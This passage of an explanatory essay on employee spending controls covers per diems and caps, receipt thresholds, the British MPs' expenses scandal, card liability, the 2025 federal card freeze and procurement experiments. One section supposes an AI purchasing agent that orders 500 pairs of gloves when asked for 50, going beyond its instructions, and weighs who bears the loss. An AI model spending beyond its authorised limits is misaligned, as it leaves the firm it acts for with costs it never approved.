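If the workshop reimburses her actual costs up to $90, she has no reason to stop at $50. A better dinner would cost $40 more. It is worth only $15 more to her, but she orders it because the workshop is paying. She stops at $90 because she would have to pay anything above that herself.

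| Over three days | $90 allowance | $90 cap |
|---|---|---|
| The technician spends | $150 | $270 |
| The workshop pays | $270 | $270 |
| She keeps in cash | $120 | $0 |
| What the better dinners are worth to her | – | $45 |

Under the cap, the workshop spends $120 on improvements that she values at $45. She and the workshop would both be better off with an allowance of $70 a day. The workshop would pay $210, and she would keep $60 of it in cash.

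But if she is careful and spends only $50 a day, the workshop pays $150 under a cap. When a cap and an allowance are set at the same daily amount, the employer never pays more in travel expenses under the cap, though it has to check receipts. The case for an allowance is therefore strongest when travellers tend to spend right up to a cap.

Hotels can also raise prices towards a cap, since a guest whose employer will pay $113 has little reason to look for a room at $95. Hotels follow the federal figure closely. In *General Services Administration Raises FY2027 Per Diem Rates* (2026), the industry's trade association, AHLA, applauded this year's increase.

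Allowances have drawbacks too. The technician makes $40 on each day away, so she might stretch a two-day job to three. If the allowance covers her hotel too, she might book a cheaper one an hour's drive from the course and arrive tired. The incentive also works only if the delegate wants to keep the money, which is a safe assumption about most employees but not about an AI agent.

### How does the United States set its rates?

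The US government uses a cap for hotels and an allowance for meals. For the year that began in October 2026, the standard rate is $181 a day, with up to $113 for a hotel and $68 for meals and small expenses, according to GSA's *FY 2027 per diem highlights*. Rates are higher in 295 areas, where the daily meal rate is between $68 and $92.

Federal travellers receive 75% of the meal rate on the first and last days of a trip. If the technician worked for a federal agency, she would receive $51 + $68 + $51 = $170 for meals on her three-day trip at the standard rate, and she would keep whatever she did not spend. The agency would also repay what she spent on two hotel nights, up to $226, so only the agency would save money if she chose a cheaper room.

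GSA bases the hotel rates on what mid-priced hotels charge. It takes their average daily rate and subtracts 5%, according to Hospitality Net's *2025/26 Federal Per-Diem Update*, so a city where such hotels average $200 a night would get a cap of $190. The prices come from the 12 months to March, according to the hotel consultancy HVS, so they are at least six months old when the new rates begin in October and at least 18 months old when those rates expire. GSA often sets seasonal rates where prices differ by at least 15% for two months or more. In Madison, Wisconsin, for example, the cap is $113 from November to March and $138 for the rest of the year.

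Caps set by the same method pay for very different rooms in different cities. The cap covers a four-star hotel in Arlington, Texas, and 96% of the hotel rates that the booking company Engine found in Aurora, Colorado, according to Local News 8's *New lodging per diem rates for work travel are out* (2026). A traveller there can choose far more comfort than the job requires without breaking a rule. Where the cap is too low, the agency can reimburse the actual cost or ask GSA to review the rate.

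### Why do private employers use the federal rates?

Tax law gives private employers a reason to use the same figures. Money that a US employer gives its staff normally counts as wages, unless it repays business expenses under an "accountable plan", which requires employees to account for what they spent and return any excess.

With a per diem, an employee must show the time, place and business purpose of the trip but does not have to prove how much she spent, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS announces special per diem rates for travel away from home*. The tax authorities accept the allowance as proof of the amount, up to the federal rate. She can receive $68 for a day's meals, spend $40, and keep the remaining $28 tax-free.

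Any allowance above the federal rate is generally taxable unless records of actual costs support it, according to Engine's *IRS Per Diem Rates for 2026*. If the workshop were a private firm in a standard-rate area, $22 of its $90 meal allowance would be taxable on a full day of travel. An employer that doesn't want to look up every city can use two combined rates for hotel and meals, which since October 2026 have been $329 a day in expensive places and $230 elsewhere.

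The required records address the weakness of an allowance, which is that an employee can profit by claiming a day of travel she didn't take. She can't profit by inflating the price of a dinner, because the price doesn't affect what she receives.

### What happens just below a receipt threshold?

Employers that repay actual costs often ask for receipts only above a certain amount, to save paperwork on small claims. US tax rules generally require receipts for lodging and for other travel expenses of $75 or more.

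Some employees take advantage of these thresholds. *I've Got Your Number* (1999), an article on using digit patterns in audits, describes a company whose payment records contained an abnormal number of $24.50 travel claims. The company required a voucher for claims of $25 or more. The pattern shows that employees were choosing the amount, though some may have been honest people who had lost the receipt for a $31 taxi ride and claimed what they could without it.

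*Tax Enforcement Using a Hybrid Between Self- and Third-Party Reporting* (Clifford and Mavrokonstantis, 2019) gives a better measure of the effect, using tax returns from Cyprus. People there could deduct charitable donations without receipts up to a threshold, which before 2003 rose in steps with salary. The threshold was 100 Cyprus pounds for people who earned slightly less than 10,000 pounds and 150 for those who earned slightly more. The two groups should otherwise have been much alike, so a jump in claims at that salary was probably due to the threshold. The study found that people claimed an extra 70 cents for every extra pound they could claim without a receipt.

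Larger claims could have reflected larger donations. To test this, the researchers used a change in 2008, when Cyprus adopted the euro and the threshold rose from 150 pounds to the equivalent of about 175. The authorities published the new threshold after the tax year had ended, when it was too late for anyone to donate more, but claims still moved towards it. The researchers concluded that at least 64% of the response came from changes in what people reported rather than what they gave.

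People who change what they report aren't always being dishonest, since someone who had given 175 pounds without getting a receipt could now claim all of it. Expense claims also differ from tax deductions in that an employee gets back the full amount of a false claim, while a taxpayer saves only the tax on it. But the employee's manager may know that she never took the taxi she claimed for.

A $75 threshold limits the size of each false claim but, like a single-purchase limit on a card, doesn't limit the number of claims. One invented $74 claim a week would cost the employer $3,848 a year. Teampay, which sells expense software, argues that the threshold keeps any fraud small, but it also sensibly advises employers to look closely at anyone who submits many claims just under the threshold.

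Lowering the threshold leaves less room for false claims but creates more paperwork. The British House of Commons lowered its threshold from £250 to £25 in April 2008 and rejected a threshold of zero as impractical, The Independent reported.

Receipts may also be losing some of their value as evidence. In a survey of 2,000 American and British workers for Emburse, another expense software company, four in ten of the Americans said they had used AI to make a fake receipt. Emburse benefits from a high figure, and 6% had only replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. Even a genuine receipt doesn't show whether the price of the dinner was reasonable.

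### Who decides what is reasonable?

An employer that repays "reasonable" costs avoids applying the same figure to every city, but it needs someone to judge each bill. The traveller judges first, when she books, and her manager usually reviews the bill after the trip, when she has already paid. If the manager refuses the claim, the traveller has to cover the bill herself, so many managers will probably approve a doubtful one.

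The answer also depends on what the manager compares the bill with. Suppose the technician pays $260 a night for the hotel where the course takes place. A hotel three miles away charges $180, but she would need two $25 taxi rides a day, bringing the cost to $230. A manager who compares only room prices sees $80 of waste, one who includes the taxis sees $30, and one who also values the technician's time may see none. The technician might also compare her hotel with the one her manager stayed in last month.

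Employers and travellers also disagree about facts that only the traveller knows. She may say that the cheaper hotel was full, and a month later nobody can easily check. An employer can avoid some of these disputes by telling travellers in advance what their hotel price will be compared with, such as the middle price of three suitable hotels, and asking them to save a record of the alternatives when they book.

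### The British parliamentary expenses scandal

The British Parliament shows what can happen when nobody settles the comparison in advance. Members of Parliament (MPs) from outside inner London could claim the cost of a second home, because they worked both at Westminster and in their constituencies. Until 2009 they could also claim for furniture, televisions, repairs, cleaning and gardening there. In 2003 the rules required documents only for "large items of expenditure" under this allowance, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament.

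*66.6* (Talbot, 2009) counted 366 MPs, more than half of the House of Commons, who claimed between £20,000 and the limit of £23,083 in one year. This fits the idea that people spend up to a cap, but London housing is expensive, and an MP whose real costs were £30,000 would also have claimed the maximum. High prices are a weaker explanation for the food claims. The Independent's *So why don't MPs claim for lunch?* reported that more than 30 MPs claimed the £400 monthly maximum for food in every month of one year. Their food bills are unlikely to have reached £400 every month, because Parliament takes a long summer break.

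Besley and Larcinese (2010) reached a more favourable view in *Working or shirking?*, which examined claims of all kinds between 2001 and 2004. Features of MPs' constituencies, such as distance from London, had the clearest influence on what they claimed. The average second-home claim was £15,483, well below the highest of £20,091. But because the study used totals, it cannot show whether an MP needed the television.

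For MPs with mortgages, the incentive was worse than under an ordinary cap, because the taxpayer paid the interest and the MP kept any profit from selling the house. Spending more could make an MP richer, while the technician's extra $40 only bought her a better dinner. Some MPs allegedly changed which home they called their second home whenever they stood to gain financially.

Officials did have a standard for some purchases, but they kept it secret from MPs. Under the "John Lewis list", named after a department store, officials could approve up to £750 for a television and £10,000 for a kitchen, according to *MPs' expenses* (2009). Secrecy made it harder for MPs to claim exactly the limit, but it also prevented honest MPs from finding out what was reasonable.

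A newspaper obtained the detailed claims in 2009, and the public outcry led to an official review of past payments by Sir Thomas Legg, a former civil servant. According to The Independent, he found that "the rules were vague" and that MPs had certified their own claims. The rules gave no maximum for cleaning, so he set one of £2,000 a year and applied it to past claims. About one MP in 14 had claimed more. MPs and unions objected that the limit implied an unfairly low hourly wage for cleaners.

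Legg asked MPs to repay £1.3 million, more than half of it for mortgages. Of the 75 who appealed, 44 succeeded, according to Full Fact's *Legg passes judgement on expenses*. MPs with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean most of Legg's decisions were wrong. Sir Paul Kennedy, the retired judge who heard the appeals, reduced one demand from £41,057 to nothing and wrote that he was "at a loss to understand" Legg's reasoning, as Channel 4's *It's not only MPs who are arguing over Commons expenses* reported. Kennedy called the later limits on cleaning and gardening "a rational response to a difficult problem", according to The Irish Times' *British MPs told to pay back £1.1m*, but objected to accusing MPs of impropriety for exceeding limits that didn't exist when they made their claims.

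The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *MPs' expenses and allowances* (2009) proposed a clearer comparison, with Parliament normally paying for the equivalent of a one-bedroom flat within reasonable reach of Westminster and MPs paying the difference if they wanted something bigger. It also recommended ending mortgage claims and replacing a £25 nightly allowance, which had required no receipts, with receipted claims for evening meals.

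Parliament gave control of the rules and payments to a new body, the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), so MPs no longer set their own limits. IPSA pays no claim without the evidence it requires, although in 2008 the Commons had judged it impractical to require receipts for everything. MPs can claim for food only when they have to stay overnight outside both London and their constituency, and never for alcohol, according to IPSA's *Information relating to MPs' expenses policy*. These rules leave much less to argue about, but they take more work to apply. By December 2011 a committee of MPs had concluded that the system cost taxpayers too much and took up too much of members' time, though it still supported independent regulation, according to UK Parliament's *Operation of the Parliamentary Standards Act 2009 report published* (2011).

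## Who pays for misuse, and does the threat of punishment deter it?

An employee who pays for a trip herself bears the cost if her employer rejects the claim. With a company card, the bank pays the seller, and the card contract determines who must repay the bank. Mastercard's *MasterCoverage*, a brochure on insurance against card misuse, defines three kinds of contract.

| Contract | Who owes the bank | Who loses if an employee buys a $180 barbecue and disappears |
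|---|---|---|
| Corporate liability | The employer | The employer |
| Individual liability | The employee | The bank, and also the employer if it has already reimbursed her |
| Joint and several liability | Both, each for the full amount | The employer |

Federal purchasing cards work in the first way and most federal travel cards in the second.

### When is a charge "unauthorised"?

US law limits what customers owe for unauthorised use of both business and personal cards. According to *Comment for 1026.12*, the official commentary from the consumer finance regulator CFPB, a customer generally owes at most $50 for what a thief buys with a stolen card. If the thief uses only the card number, for example to order online, the customer owes nothing.

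According to America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, card use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card and the customer gained nothing from the use. Apparent authority exists when the customer's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to think that the buyer has permission.

An office manager who buys herself a barbecue on the workshop's card was authorized to use it. The ban on personal purchases is an agreement between her and the workshop, and neither the shop nor the bank could tell she was breaking it. The commentary covers a very similar case, in which a customer gives a card to a coworker who exceeds the permission given. The customer still owes for the purchases unless it has told the issuer that the coworker may no longer use the card. This seems a fair division of the risk,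 since the workshop chose her and set her limits, while the bank saw only a $180 purchase at a hardware shop.

Larger employers may also have less protection against thieves. When ten or more employees have cards from one issuer, the employer and the issuer can agree to drop the $50 limit. The U.S. Code's *Business credit cards; limits on liability of employees* bars them from passing the extra liability on to an employee. But the regulation sets no limit on what an employee may owe for her own misuse.

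### How can the employer get its money back?

Disputing a charge works best when the seller made the mistake. The workshop can dispute a duplicate charge or a drill that never arrived, but it has weaker grounds to dispute the barbecue, because the shop delivered what the office manager ordered. Somebody also has to notice the error. The Congressional Research Service cites an audit that found an estimated $177,187 of duplicate charges at one agency, and notes that the government often pays fraudulent charges in full when approving officials miss them.

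The employer may have to recover the money from the employee through repayment, deductions from pay where the law allows them, or a lawsuit. But the cardholder may not be the one who chose the purchase. In 2008 GAO recommended that officials who tell a cardholder to buy them a personal item repay the cost themselves.

The card networks also insure employers against misuse at no extra charge. The table compares the terms in Visa (2018) with Mastercard's.

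| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per cardholder | $100,000 | $25,000 with two to four cards, $100,000 with five or more |
| Must the employee leave? | Yes | Yes |
| Time to cancel the card, for full cover | Two business days from notice of departure | Two business days from departure |
| Charges covered | Billed up to 75 days before notice, or made up to 14 days after | From 75 days before departure to 14 days after |
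| Time to submit a claim | 90 days from notice | 90 days from the card's cancellation |

Both programmes cover misuse only if the employee's job ends, whether by dismissal or resignation. Commerce Bank's *Visa Liability* describes the Visa programme as also covering misuse by current employees. That contradicts Visa's own terms, unless Visa has changed them since 2018.

The insurance mainly covers charges that did not benefit the employer, so it would pay for the barbecue but not for a split purchase of shelving. Mastercard also excludes purchases by a firm's owners and convenience cheques like those the Forest Service employee wrote to her boyfriend.

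The 75-day limit matters most in a long fraud. Suppose a cardholder steals $4,000 a month for 14 months, the median duration of billing schemes in ACFE's survey. The employer loses $56,000. Because 75 days include only two or three monthly statements, Visa's insurance would cover $8,000 to $12,000 of that, plus anything charged since the last statement.

### The deterrence condition

Punishment can also prevent misuse, if employees expect it. Let *G* be what an employee gains from misuse, *p* the chance that the employer detects it, and *F* everything she loses if it does, including any repayment. For someone who cares only about money, misuse is unattractive when

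*p* × *F* > *G*

If the barbecue is worth $180 to the office manager and she has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $1,800 to deter her. If the chance is one in 100, the penalty has to exceed $18,000.

Repayment alone cannot make the expected penalty exceed the $180 she gained, even if detection is certain. She would only end up back where she started if the workshop caught her, and would otherwise have a free barbecue. If she would also lose her job, at a cost of $20,000 in lost pay, even a 1% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of $201.80, which is more than she gained.

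Repayment matters more when thefts add up. Suppose she makes 100 such purchases in a year, worth $18,000, and a year-end audit has a 1% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If she would lose only her job, the expected penalty is about $12,700, which is less than she gains. If the workshop also finds the other 99 purchases through the audit and she has to repay them all, the expected penalty rises to about $24,100, which is more than she gains.

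Real employees are harder to predict. Many would not steal even if they were sure to get away with it, and others underestimate their chances of getting caught. The condition also does not apply to honest mistakes. The new cardholder who did not realise she had split her desiccant order was not weighing a penalty against a gain.

### What penalties did employees receive?

GAO's 2008 audit describes what happened in several cases.

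| What the cardholder did | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote cheques to a live-in boyfriend (Forest Service) | $642,000 | 21 months in prison, 36 months of supervision, full repayment |
| Bought two vehicles without the required waiver (Department of Agriculture) | Nearly $80,000 | No action by managers |
| Took more than 100 cash advances for personal gain (Department of the Interior) | $24,300 | Resigned to avoid discipline; the bank held the cardholder liable |
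| Joined internet dating services (Postal Service) | Over $1,100 | Repaid the money; no discipline for the charges |
| Charged meals at two conferences (a Treasury bureau) | $280 | Repaid the money, received a counselling letter and gave up the card |

The vehicles appeared to be for official use, but the cardholder told his supervisor that he had broken the policy on purpose because he disagreed with it.

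In November 2006, the Postal Service removed the postmaster who had joined the dating services, after a separate investigation into pornography on a government computer. It agreed to let him stay on sick leave until he retired the following May. His only penalty for the card charges was repaying the $1,100 he had taken. A colleague who knew only this would conclude that a person caught stealing just has to return the money, which deters nobody who thinks they might not be caught.

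GAO chose these cases for what they revealed, so they don't show what penalty is typical. It also didn't compare misuse before and after an agency became stricter, so the audit is not direct evidence of how well punishment deters. The threat probably does discourage small thefts, because a secure job is worth far more than anything a small theft would bring. But the threat depends on someone checking, and the Forest Service failed to notice its employee's cheques for six years.

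### What if no employee made the choice?

Suppose the workshop asks an AI agent to order 50 pairs of gloves at $12 a pair, and it orders 500. The workshop gets a bill for $6,000 instead of $600, although nobody stole anything. The agent owns nothing, so it cannot repay the difference, and it has no salary to lose. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that existing US law cannot hold it responsible either. In the deterrence condition, *F* is zero, so raising the chance of detection does not deter the agent. The workshop can switch the agent off to prevent further losses, but that is not a legal penalty.

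The misuse insurance doesn't fit this case. Mastercard defines employees as "persons working for the company" and excludes charges by anyone else. Visa's claim form has fields for the employee's hire date and Social Security number. If the AI agent had used the office manager's card, the workshop might argue that the charge was hers, but she would have to leave her job before the workshop could file a claim. Even then, the claim would probably fail because gloves are useful to a workshop.

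### Does the order bind the firm?

The workshop probably has to honour the order. Software is not a legal entity and cannot make agreements for itself, but it can form contracts for its user under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025). This 1999 model law applies in 49 states and the District of Columbia. A contract can be valid even if no person reviewed it, according to Captain Compliance's *Your AI Just Bought Something. Now What?* Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that individuals can get out of some automated contracts if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, but a company may not qualify for that exception.

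Legal scholars also look to agency law, the rules on when an agent's acts bind the principal it acts for. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that these rules protect sellers, who would bear the cost of every bad decision if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that the principal is responsible for managing how much authority its agent appears to have. A shop that receives an ordinary-looking order for 500 pairs could therefore hold the workshop to it, but the workshop would have a better case if the shop knew that the AI agent was authorized to order only 50.

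Courts might not apply these rules to software in the same way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal agency as a relationship in which one *person* can bind another, and notes that principals often try to avoid liability by denying that the relationship existed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) also says it is unclear how the doctrines will adapt to software that learns or operates autonomously.

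A firm can also face claims unrelated to the price of the goods. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, the court held that a user's permission does not override a seller's ban on AI shopping agents.

### Who bears the loss between the bank, the firm and the AI provider?

The law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled who owes the bank. According to its *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a customer who gives payment credentials to someone else, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting payments, unless the customer has told the bank that it withdrew permission or unless the bank broke its own security procedures. The same principle makes the workshop pay for the office manager's barbecue.

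Stripe's card agreement also makes a company liable for its authorised users' compliance. On one type of corporate card, American Express holds companies liable for charges outside the limits they set. An AI agent that uses Ramp has no separate identity and spends with the cards, funds and permissions of the employee who connected it. Ramp's audit log records the purchase as made by the agent on that employee's behalf, so an investigation may begin with someone who never saw the order. Punishing the employee might encourage clearer instructions, but it would not stop the software from misreading them.

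It is much less clear whether the firm can recover the loss from the AI provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the AI agent understood and what records exist. In its example, a flight meets all of a traveller's stated requirements but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the bank can see what an AI agent spent but not what the customer authorised, so it may not be able to help settle such an argument.

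Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, writes that there is no rule yet for who bears the loss when an AI agent stays within its budget but departs from its instructions. She suggests settling this in advance, for example by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it assigned certain losses from counterfeit cards to businesses that had not adopted chip cards.

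Her test would sometimes be hard to apply. If the workshop wrote "50 pairs" and the software ordered 500, the provider seems to be at fault, but the workshop could have prevented the order with almost no effort by setting a $1,000 limit. If the workshop had asked for "enough gloves for the winter", the case against the provider would be weaker still.

American Express plans to cover some of these losses itself. An executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the industry had not worked out how to handle errors made by the AI agent rather than the buyer or seller. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company would reimburse customers for purchases that differ from what they approved. The agent would have to be registered and have sent American Express the approved request, and the customer would have to try to return the goods first. Unlike the insurance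 against employee misuse, this protection would cover honest mistakes and would not require anyone to leave their job. But it may exclude requests nobody can verify, such as for the "best" gloves, and the terms don't specify whether corporate cards qualify.

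## When does tighter control cost more than it saves?

An organisation that cannot recover a loss can still try to prevent the next one, usually by lowering limits or requiring more approvals. Tighter controls can reduce misuse, but they also take up staff time and keep people from buying things they need. In an unusually strict case, the US government cut the limits on hundreds of thousands of employees' cards to $1 in 2025.

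### The 2025 card freeze

On 26 February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to freeze employees' purchasing and travel cards for 30 days, with exceptions for disaster relief and other critical services. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, had already begun working with agencies to reduce the number of cards. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by 23 March, DOGE had counted 298,903 cards that agencies had deactivated or limited to $1. These were more than half of the cards DOGE had reviewed by then. But based on GSA's account totals for fiscal year 2023, the 35,493 purchasing cards among them were only about 5% of all federal purchasing cards, and the 263,410 travel cards were only about 8% of all federal travel cards.

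The order expired on 28 March, but some restrictions continued. In its *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025), GSA told agencies to keep reducing the number of cards to the minimum they needed to function. Agencies had to report exceptions weekly from March. From August, they had to report monthly and include the number of cards with limits above $1. GSA enforced the guidance until 13 January 2026.

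The government had a reasonable case for removing some cards. Musk pointed out that there were about twice as many cards as employees, and earlier audits had found many unused cards. A $1 limit is also easy to reverse. GSA called it "a commonly used risk mitigation best practice" and said it had a process for approving essential purchases (Ivanova, 2025, *Elon Musk's DOGE slapped a $1 limit on government credit cards*). GSA already kept its own employees' travel cards at $1 between approved trips. A $1 limit works when someone raises it before the employee needs the card.

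DOGE's $1 card freeze disrupted routine purchases at several federal agencies. Ivanova describes a Food and Drug Administration laboratory that was running out of pipette tips, and Environmental Protection Agency staff who could not buy liquid nitrogen for their sample freezers and bartered with other divisions for supplies. Treasury lawyers temporarily lost access to PACER, the electronic system for federal court records. *DOGE's $1 card freeze hits research on lifesaving military gear* (Ma, 2025) reports that the freeze threatened to stop about 100 purchases a week by Army researchers who test helmets and body armour. The Army exempted genealogists who trace the families of missing soldiers.

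The freeze also disrupted maintenance and inspections. For *‘The hatchet’*, Northey, Willson and colleagues (2025) interviewed Army Corps of Engineers staff who needed new approvals to travel to dams for inspections. Park rangers reported that utility bills went unpaid and that controlled burns, which reduce wildfire risk, were cancelled. The Geological Survey got exemptions for the most urgent work on its network of more than 12,000 stream gauges, but an employee expected the network to deteriorate if the limits stayed. Most of these accounts come from anonymous employees, so they show which kinds of work the freeze interrupted but not how often.

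Having fewer people make the same purchases can also create a queue. The National Park Service planned to route most card purchases through one cardholder per region. At another agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service, the wildlife refuges in one region make more than 22,000 card purchases a year. One person handling them would have to complete about 88 every working day, or one every five and a half minutes.

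The Interior Department defended the freeze as a way to cut unnecessary costs, but did not answer questions about its effect on operations. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group that has long criticised misuse of government cards, said the administration had taken out "the hatchet rather than the scalpel".

### Did the freeze save money?

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the freeze. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some of the estimates behind DOGE's claim to have saved $110 billion on contracts, grants and leases were incorrect or lacked evidence, but the audit did not cover cards. DOGE closed on 4 July 2026, and the White House does not plan a final report on its performance, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news service.

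The programme's total spending changed little between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, as the table of GSA's figures shows. The number of transactions is total spending divided by the average transaction value.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $39.7 billion | $39.4 billion | −0.8% |
| Average transaction | $441 | $480 | +8.8% |
| Transactions | 90.0 million | 82.1 million | −8.8% |
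| Refunds from banks | $506 million | $471 million | −6.9% |

Federal staff made about 8 million fewer transactions but spent almost as much. These figures cannot isolate the effect of the freeze, because they include nearly five months before it began, as well as fuel cards, which it did not cover. Prices and the number of federal employees also changed. Even a sharp fall in spending would not necessarily have saved money. An agency saves money when it skips a purchase it didn't need, but a laboratory that postpones buying pipette tips still pays for them later and loses work in the meantime.

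Some offices also bought more just before the freeze. Park Service leaders told staff to fill their vehicles' fuel tanks and make urgent purchases while their cards still worked. The number of deactivated cards is an even weaker measure of savings, because cancelling an unused card saves almost no money, though it removes the risk that someone will misuse the card.

### An experiment with purchasing officers in Punjab

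A field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, gives much better evidence about approvals because the researchers randomly chose who received more authority. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat worked with the provincial government and about 600 procurement officers, who buy goods for public offices. Normally, the Accountant General's office must check these officers' paperwork before the government pays, which is called pre-audit.

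The researchers divided the officers into four groups. The first received more authority over purchases, including some cash to spend without pre-audit and a fixed list of the documents the Accountant General's staff could demand. The second could earn bonuses for getting good value. The third received both, and the fourth continued as before. The researchers then compared the prices the officers paid for ordinary goods such as paper and pens, adjusted for quality.

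More authority alone reduced prices by about 9%, with no loss of quality. Bonuses had little effect on average.

The results depended heavily on which local Accountant General's office supervised the officers. Some offices held up many approvals until the end of the financial year, and giving officers more authority reduced prices most under those offices. Bonuses worked only under offices that did not cause such delays. This makes sense if delay was a large part of the problem. A seller who expects to wait months for payment will probably charge more, and an officer cannot earn a bonus by bargaining if somebody else controls when the seller gets paid.

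In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, the researchers conclude that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places. They recommend giving officers more authority and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards. They also warn that the long-term effects could differ, since jobs with more authority might attract more dishonest applicants. A low price is only part of good purchasing, because an officer can get an excellent price for paper the office doesn't need.

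### Waste that enriches nobody

In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) used purchases of standard goods by Italian public bodies to test whether high prices come from dishonest buyers, as people who design purchasing controls often assume. They distinguished active waste, which benefits the decision maker, from passive waste, which does not. Paying €1,200 for a €900 laptop is active waste if the buyer does it in return for a bribe, and passive waste if he doesn't know the usual price or the rules make it hard to use a cheaper shop.

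High prices can come from either corruption or passive waste, so the researchers looked at what happened after Italy created a central purchasing agency, Consip, in 2000. Consip negotiated prices that any public body could use. A corrupt buyer would have reason to avoid Consip, because using it would end the bribes, while a buyer who had merely been paying too much would be glad to switch. If the bodies that had paid the most were also the most likely to switch, their high prices were probably passive waste.

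On this reasoning, passive waste made up 83% of the total. The working-paper version, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008), also found that the central administration paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods, with local government in between.

The estimate depends on buyers having had a free choice about using Consip. For part of the period the law required some or all public bodies to use it, although they could opt out by declaring that its products did not meet their needs. A corrupt buyer might also have switched to Consip to avoid attention once everyone could see its prices. Some of the waste counted as passive could therefore have been active.

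If the estimate is roughly right, a control aimed only at bribery can easily increase total waste. It could eliminate at most €17 of every €100 wasted. If the extra paperwork raised the €83 of passive waste by more than about 20%, to over €100, total waste would increase even if bribery disappeared.

### When buyers did worse on their own

The same Italian data also show that letting public bodies buy for themselves can be expensive. In *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023) estimate that buying through Consip reduced prices by 20%, revising the earlier study's estimate of 28%. They also found that once Consip began to negotiate prices for a type of good, public bodies that continued to buy it for themselves paid 22% less on average.

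The saving came mainly from complex goods, such as laptops and projectors, and from less competent buyers. Prices stayed lower even when Consip had no current deal for a good, which suggests that buyers had learned what it should cost. If buyers had only been using Consip as a threat in negotiations, prices should have risen when its deal expired.

Buying through a central purchaser can also take longer. Lotti and colleagues cite a study of Italian medical devices in which centralised purchases cost 15% less but took 20% longer to arrive. At those rates, a hospital buying a €1,000 device that normally takes ten days to arrive would save €150 and wait two more days. The saving is worth the wait for a spare, but possibly not for a device that a patient needs now.

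### Spending before a budget expires

A fixed annual budget is one of the strictest controls on total spending, but it can also make people buy things they hardly need. An office has good reason to keep some money in reserve for emergencies, but most US agencies lose whatever they have not committed by 30 September, so the office gives up nothing by spending what is left just before then. Suppose the workshop keeps $3,000 in reserve and nothing goes wrong. If it spends that money in the last week on spare tools that are worth only $1,000 to it, $2,000 is wasted even though no one has broken a rule.

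Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, examined 14.6 million federal purchases worth $2.6 trillion from 2004 to 2009. Agencies made 8.7% of the spending in the last week of the year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Liebman and Mahoney also compared official quality ratings for 686 large information technology projects. Those that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating.

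The Department of Justice could carry unused technology money into the next year, and it did not rush to spend that money at year-end. It spent 3.4% of its technology budget in the last week of the year, compared with 9.3% of its other purchasing money. Its late technology projects were also no worse than its earlier ones, although there were few to compare.

The researchers' model suggests that even a short grace period would achieve almost three-quarters of the benefit of letting agencies carry money over indefinitely. But an agency still has an incentive to spend everything if it expects Congress to cut its next budget by the amount left over. Chicago Booth's summary of the study adds that carrying money over gives Congress less control and could let officials put off spending they should do now.

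These projects were far larger than card purchases, but Fort Stewart's year-end gifts followed the same pattern.

### Why do the results differ?

The controls in these studies did different things for the buyer. In Punjab, the Accountant General's office mainly gave or withheld permission, and it could be slow. Consip supplied a price that many buyers could not have worked out themselves. In the Colombian contracts described earlier, the stricter procedure brought in about twice as many bidders. A control can lower the price of an honest purchase by adding information or competition, but requiring a signature can do so only if the person signing knows something the buyer doesn't.

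The 2025 freeze often moved decisions to people who knew less about the purchase. Environmental Protection Agency staff had to clear transactions above $50,000 with the agency's DOGE team. A former official told Northey and colleagues that even managers were not in a position to second-guess the spending decisions of their staff at an emergency.

The value of an approval step also depends on how buyers would behave without it. It prevents little misuse if officers are mostly honest and know the market, but it could be worthwhile, even if slow, where they often steal or don't know what things should cost. An organisation therefore needs to estimate its own misuse before it can tell whether a result from Punjab or Italy applies to it.

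### The total cost of a control

The cost of any set of spending controls has three parts:

total cost = misuse + checking + delay and purchases not made

Tightening a control usually reduces misuse but increases paperwork and delay. The earlier break-even calculation for purchasing cards compared misuse with paperwork, but left out delay and the purchases that people give up on because asking is too much trouble.

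Suppose an approving official must authorise every purchase above some threshold in advance. Let *A* be the amount of a purchase, *m* the chance that it is misuse and *e* the share of misuse that the official stops. Let *k* be the cost of staff time for each approval, and *d* the average cost of the delay and of purchases not made. If misuse loses the whole amount, approval is worthwhile when

*m* × *e* × *A* > *k* + *d*

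so the threshold should be at

*A* = (*k* + *d*) ÷ (*m* × *e*)

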